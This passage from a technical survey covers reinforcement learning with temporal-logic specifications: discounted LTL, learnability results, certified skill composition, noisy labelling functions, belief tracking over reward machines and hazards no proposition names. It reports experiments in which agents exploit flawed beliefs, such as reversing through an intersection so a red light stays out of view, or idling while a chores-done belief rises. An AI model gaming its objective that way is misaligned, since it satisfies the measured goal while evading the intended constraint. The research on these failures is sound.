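A designer can also change the objective instead of adding knowledge about the environment. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) studies a version of LTL that gives each run a score between 0 and 1. With a discount factor λ below 1, "eventually p" scores λⁿ if p first becomes true at step n. "Always p" scores 1 − λⁿ if p first fails at step n, and 1 if it never fails.

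Discounted LTL is provably PAC-learnable without further assumptions, because the distant future hardly affects the score. With a discount factor of λ = 0.99, everything after the first 459 steps changes the score by at most 0.01.

This is a large concession for an avoidance clause. Suppose one robot is certain to break a decoration at step 500, while another has a 2% chance of breaking one immediately and otherwise never does. With λ = 0.99, the first robot scores 0.993 and the second 0.98, although the second is far more likely to satisfy the original clause.

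"And" takes the lower of two scores, so a fast route that breaks something can also outscore a slower one that doesn't. Suppose a clean delivery takes 100 steps, while a shortcut takes 70 but breaks a decoration at step 69. The clean route scores 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37. The shortcut scores 0.49, the lower of 0.49 for delivery and 0.50 for avoidance, so the robot takes the shortcut.

If different operators have different discount factors, the best policy may also need unlimited memory, for example to count how long the robot has waited. Alur, Bastani and colleagues show that finite memory is enough when the whole formula uses a single factor, by building a reward machine whose discounted reward equals the score.

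*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gives a general condition, uniform continuity, that covers such cases. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every ε, there is some H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. The paper proves that every such objective is PAC-learnable in terms of samples. It also proves that a learning algorithm can compute the policy if a program can approximate the score to any accuracy.

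Reward machines with discounted reward meet this condition. A plain "never" clause doesn't, because two runs can agree for any number of steps before one breaks a decoration and scores 0 while the other scores 1. An objective that scores every run either 0 or 1 can be uniformly continuous only if the score is always settled within a fixed number of steps, which matches the earlier theorem about LTL.

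The condition also covers several methods that approximate LTL using discount factors close to 1. Their objectives are PAC-learnable for any fixed factors, but the factors needed to make the result optimal for the original formula depend on the unknown probabilities.

### Finding the best policy without knowing it

A learner can also give up the deadline and aim only to find the right policy eventually. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that this is possible for every LTL formula. The method translates the formula into a reward machine and maximises the long-run average reward instead of the discounted reward. The reward machine must take the environment's states and actions as input, because labels alone are not enough. The learner finds the policy by solving a series of discounted problems whose discount factors approach 1.

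Palasamudram and colleagues strengthened this result in 2026 for reachability, to which one can reduce other LTL tasks. In stage k, their algorithm assumes that the smallest transition probability is at least 1/2ᵏ and looks for a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the best, with a failure probability of at most 1/2ᵏ. At some stage, the assumption becomes correct. Later, the permitted error becomes smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, so any policy within that error is optimal. The stages' failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

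From some stage on, every policy the algorithm produces is optimal. But the algorithm can't detect when it has reached that stage, because the stage depends on the smallest probability and on the gap between policies. The paper's worst-case bound on the gap is tiny. For 12 states, four actions and probabilities in multiples of one fifth, the bound guarantees a small enough error only from stage 343 on.

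In tests on nine standard benchmarks, optimal policies appeared much sooner, at a median of stage 2. On one benchmark, the algorithm found an optimal policy long before it had evidence that the policy was optimal, because its upper and lower bounds on the best success probability began to converge only around stage 16.

### Does composition help?

The impossibility theorem still applies when a patrol is split into skills. The two buttons could be two patrol skills, one of which has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking something in each round. An agent that has to learn by practice which skill is the risky one needs as many rounds as before.

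Composition helps if the skills are already fixed and certified. The theorem is about learning in an unknown environment, but a skill is certified using a model of the environment, so the agent has nothing left to learn about the skill's risks. Suppose a designer proves that one skill takes the robot from anywhere in room A to room B with probability 1, without touching a decoration, and that another does the same from B to A. These proofs about two short trips are enough to show that alternating between the skills forever satisfies the patrol formula with probability 1.

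Certificates that guarantee success with probability below 1, including every bound from a reach-avoid supermartingale, don't combine this way, because the product of their probabilities falls to zero over an endless patrol. The designer needs either a proof that covers every possible disturbance or a certificate for infinite runs that establishes probability 1.

Ordinary certificates can be enough for a fixed number of rounds. To guarantee 100 rounds with probability 95%, each of the two skills must succeed with probability 99.974%, which requires a λ of about 3,900.

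A limited service period also makes the guarantee less sensitive to errors in the model. Suppose the model's probability for any event at each step is wrong by at most one in a million. Over 1,000 steps, the true probability of avoiding every decoration is at most 0.001 below the certified probability. Over an endless patrol, the same error can make the true probability 0 when the certified probability is 1.

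## When the agent misreads which propositions hold

The guarantees so far apply to the labelled run, the sequence of propositions that the labelling function outputs. If the labels are wrong, the labelled run can satisfy the formula while the robot breaks decorations. Most methods assume the labels are correct. Jackermeier and colleagues list StructLTL's reliance on the true labelling function as a limitation, and note that earlier methods share it.

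### From labelled runs to true ones

A labelling error is relevant if it sends the automaton to a different state than the true label would. If the robot already has its coffee, a false report of *coffee* is irrelevant, because the automaton stays in the same state either way.

In a run without relevant errors, the automaton passes through exactly the states that the true labels would produce. Every run that satisfies the formula according to its labels but not in reality therefore contains at least one relevant error, and so

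true satisfaction probability ≥ labelled satisfaction probability − P(at least one relevant error).

Suppose a delivery takes 200 steps, and each step has an independent 0.1% chance of a relevant error. The probability of no error is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.82, so about 18% of runs contain at least one. If the labelled success rate is 95%, the bound guarantees a true success rate of only 77%. If the errors aren't independent, the chance of at least one is still no more than 20%, the sum of the 200 risks. To lose at most one percentage point, the designer needs an error rate of no more than 0.005% per step. On an endless patrol, independent errors at any fixed nonzero rate are certain to occur eventually, so the bound guarantees nothing.

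The same subtraction works if the 95% comes from a proof that assumes perfect labels, provided the policy uses labels only to track the automaton's state. In that case, the robot acts exactly as it would with perfect labels until the first relevant error.

The error rate has to be measured in the places the robot visits. A detector that always misses a decoration in one dark corner can have an average error of 0.1% if the corner appears in one test image in a thousand. A policy whose route crosses that corner encounters the error on every run. Training the policy on the detector's labels makes such a route more likely, because the labels mark the corner as free floor.

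### Which errors do harm

When the detector misses a hazard, the measured success rate goes up. At the slippery cell, the robot lands on the decoration in about 2.2% of crossings. If the robot still delivers after these accidents, the measured success rate rises from 97.8% to 98.9% when the detector misses half of them, and to 100% when it misses all of them.

A false alarm sends the automaton into its failure state even though the robot hasn't violated the specification. If all the errors in the 200-step example were false alarms, they would end 18% of runs, while real accidents would end about 2%, so roughly nine alarms in ten would be false. Later labels can't undo the mistake, because the automaton never leaves the failure state. Since the skills were trained only for earlier stages, the designer also has to decide what the robot does in that state, such as stopping and calling someone.

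If the agent wrongly marks a subgoal as reached, the next skill starts too early. Suppose the coffee sensor fires falsely on 1% of steps and the robot needs 20 steps to reach the machine. There is then an 18% chance that the automaton advances too early and the delivery skill starts from wherever the robot happens to be. The skill's success rate was measured under the usual handoff distribution, and a certificate would cover only the skill's start region, so either may not apply. Even if the delivery skill worked perfectly, the robot would arrive without coffee, and the reward machine would count the run as a success. Missing a subgoal that the robot has reached is usually less serious, because the robot can try again.

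In the coffee task, falsely reporting a decoration or missing a subgoal can't make a failed run look successful. A designer who measures the labelled success rate with the same imperfect detector therefore needs to subtract only for missed decorations and false reports of *coffee* or *office*. If these make up a fifth of the errors, the designer subtracts 4 percentage points instead of 18. It therefore makes sense to set the decoration detector to respond to weak evidence and the other two to require strong evidence, although more deliveries will then be abandoned or take longer.

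### Tracking a belief about the task's progress

A sensor that sounds accurate can still be wrong often when the thing it detects is rare. Parac and colleagues consider an office where 2 of the 108 cells have coffee. The sensor detects coffee 99% of the time when it is there and stays silent 99% of the time when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a detection is correct is

(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) ≈ 0.65.

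Their agent keeps a probability for each state of the reward machine, called a belief, instead of moving the machine to "has coffee". After one detection, the belief is 65% "has coffee" and 35% "no coffee". The policy takes this belief as an input.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, prove that such a task is equivalent to a partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives observations instead of the full state. They compare three ways of tracking the machine:

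- The naive method treats the most likely label as correct.
- Independent belief updating combines the label probabilities at each step as if they were unrelated to earlier ones.
- Temporal dependency modelling trains a network to predict the machine's state directly from the whole history.

Independent updating produces errors when the agent observes the same thing more than once. In one of their examples, a robot digs at a spot that it believes contains gold with probability 0.3. After a second dig at the same spot, its belief that it has gold rises to 0.51, although the spot either has gold or doesn't. Parac and colleagues use the same kind of update and report the same problem. If their robot stays at one cell and keeps getting the same reading, its belief that it has coffee rises from 65% to 88% and then to 96%.

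The correct belief depends on how the sensor fails. If it always makes the same mistake at a given cell, a second detection adds no information, and the belief should stay at 65%. If its errors are independent, a second detection should raise the belief to 99.5%, while a non-detection after the first detection should return it to 1.9%, the share of cells with coffee. Independent updating is wrong in all three cases. It gives 88% after two detections, whichever way the sensor fails, and 65% after a detection followed by a non-detection.

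A policy can learn to exploit such mistakes. In a driving task, Li and colleagues penalised the agent for running a red light, but its only camera faced forwards. The agent with naive tracking often reversed through the intersection, which kept the light out of its view. In a kitchen-cleaning task, the agent with independent updating often stayed in the foyer while its belief that the chores were done kept rising.

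Temporal dependency modelling did almost as well as an agent with the true labels in all the environments. Li and colleagues prove that it is consistent, meaning that with an ideal prediction model it gives exactly the right belief, even when part of the environment is hidden. The other two methods lack this property in general. But consistency doesn't limit the errors of a real network. The network also has to learn from histories marked with the true states of one particular reward machine (2,000 episodes in most of the experiments), so a new formula needs new training data.

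If the agent's belief were accurate and it reported a delivery only when its belief in "delivered" was at least 95%, at least 95% of its reports would be correct. An agent can also act to improve its belief. *Integrated Control and Active Perception in POMDPs for Temporal Logic Tasks* (2025) gives the agent separate perception actions for finding out whether its run satisfies the formula.

### Learning the reward machine from noisy labels

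The reward machine itself may also be unknown. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) keeps a belief about which propositions are true, updates it with each sensor reading, and uses it together with the rewards to infer the machine. Prob-IRM, the method of Parac and colleagues, accepts that some labels will stay wrong:

1. It records the label probabilities for each episode, and whether the episode ended in success, failure or neither. It assumes that this outcome is always correct, for example because a person checks it.
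2. It samples ten possible label sequences from each episode.
3. A logic-based learner looks for a small reward machine that agrees with most of the samples, paying a penalty for each one it leaves unexplained.
4. If the agent's beliefs at the end of episodes disagree too much with the true outcomes, the method learns a new machine.

In the office environment, Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM with first-subgoal detections that were correct 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. On the coffee task, it eventually matched an agent that had a correct hand-written reward machine. An earlier method that treats every label as correct did well without noise but much worse with it. At 80%, Prob-IRM agents learned to visit up to three locations in order, but did worse with four and mostly failed with five, because fewer successful episodes had error-free labels as the tasks got longer.

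When Parac and colleagues replaced the simulated sensors with trained classifiers, the decoration detector was the worst of the eight. Its average F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, was 0.59, compared with 0.94 for the coffee detector. Performance fell below the optimum even with the hand-written machine.

A simpler approach is to accept every proposition whose probability is above a threshold. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, tried this with detections that were correct 80% of the time. A threshold of 0.7 worked well, but one of 0.9 rejected every detection, and the agent learned nothing.

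Prob-IRM is not guaranteed to find the right machine. The noise-free method it builds on provably converges after finitely many steps, but that method has to explain every example. Because Prob-IRM may leave some examples unexplained, it can in theory alternate between two wrong machines forever, even when all the labels are correct. Parac and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice.

### Learned detectors

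In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, as the labelling function. They train a smaller classifier on its answers. To track a belief, they also use each proposition's measured rates of correct and false detections and a description of what is physically possible, for example that a locked drawer can't open. The belief can fall again if a later image contradicts an earlier detection.

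They tested this on a simulated robot arm. The classifier was right 99% of the time about whether the cube was in the drawer, but only 82% of the time about whether the drawer was open and 58% about whether the window was open. (Always answering "not open" for the window would have been right 64% of the time.) The success rates were:

| Task | naive tracking | independent updating | full belief | true labels |
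|---|---|---|---|---|
| open drawer and window | 59% | 49% | 98% | 98% |
| close and lock both | 16% | 13% | 53% | 97% |
| put cube in drawer | 84% | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| put cube in drawer, open window | 53% | 44% | 73% | 72% |

The full belief made up for poor labels on every task except the second, the only one that required detecting a closed drawer and window.

None of these four tasks has an avoidance clause. In a grid world, Parac, Ardon and colleagues also tested "visit red, blue and green objects in order, but avoid triangles", and flipped 2% of the labels at random. The agent with the full belief succeeded in 85% of runs and the one with naive tracking in 70%, but these rates don't show how many failures came from touching a triangle. All of this evidence is experimental. The method also needs some trajectories with true labels to measure the detection rates, and its update still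 treats errors at successive steps as independent, although an agent that misreads a half-open window in one camera image will probably misread it in the next.

Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, train an agent without labelled images. The agent knows the formula and receives a reward of 1 when a run satisfies it, −1 when a run violates it and 0 otherwise. From these rewards and its images, it learns a detector and a policy for many formulas at once. On new formulas, including sequences to complete without entering lava, it did almost as well as an agent given the true labels. However, the agent has to enter lava during training to learn what lava looks like, and the rewards have to come from something that already detects lava correctly. The paper again reports measurements and gives no bound on the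 detector's errors or on violations of a new formula.

### Hazards that no proposition names

Even perfect labels can't help with a hazard that no proposition represents. As *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) explains, a labelling function groups the robot's states by label. The automaton can't distinguish between states in the same group. In the office environment of Parać and colleagues, the eight propositions are coffee, mail, office, four rooms and decoration, so decorations are the only hazard that a formula can mention.

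Suppose someone has left a laptop charging on the floor between the coffee machine and the office. The route over the laptop takes 4 steps and the route around it takes 8. The labels on both routes are empty until the robot reaches the office. With γ = 0.9, the delivery skill's values for the two routes are 0.73 and 0.48, so the robot takes the shorter one and crushes the laptop on its first delivery. It has still fetched and delivered the coffee without breaking any decorations, so the formula is true and the satisfaction probability is 1. Every test run would count as a success, and any other task that reuses the skill on this route has the same problem.

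A proposition can also be narrower than the harm it stands for. Here, *decoration* is true only when the robot is on the decoration's cell. A robot carrying a wide tray could knock over a vase from the next cell without violating the formula.

Adding a *laptop* proposition later requires more than editing the formula. A skill machine would have to record the new constraint in its state and retrain its skills. DiRL and the framework of Neary and colleagues would need new tests of every skill.

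Even a supervisor who notices the damage may not be able to teach the agent about it. Marking the run as a failure doesn't change its labels, which are identical to those of a successful delivery, so no reward machine over the eight propositions can accept one and reject the other. If most other failures involve decorations, the lowest-penalty solution for Prob-IRM leaves the laptop runs unexplained, as sensor noise would be. A designer can look for missing propositions by checking failed runs whose labels match those of successful ones.
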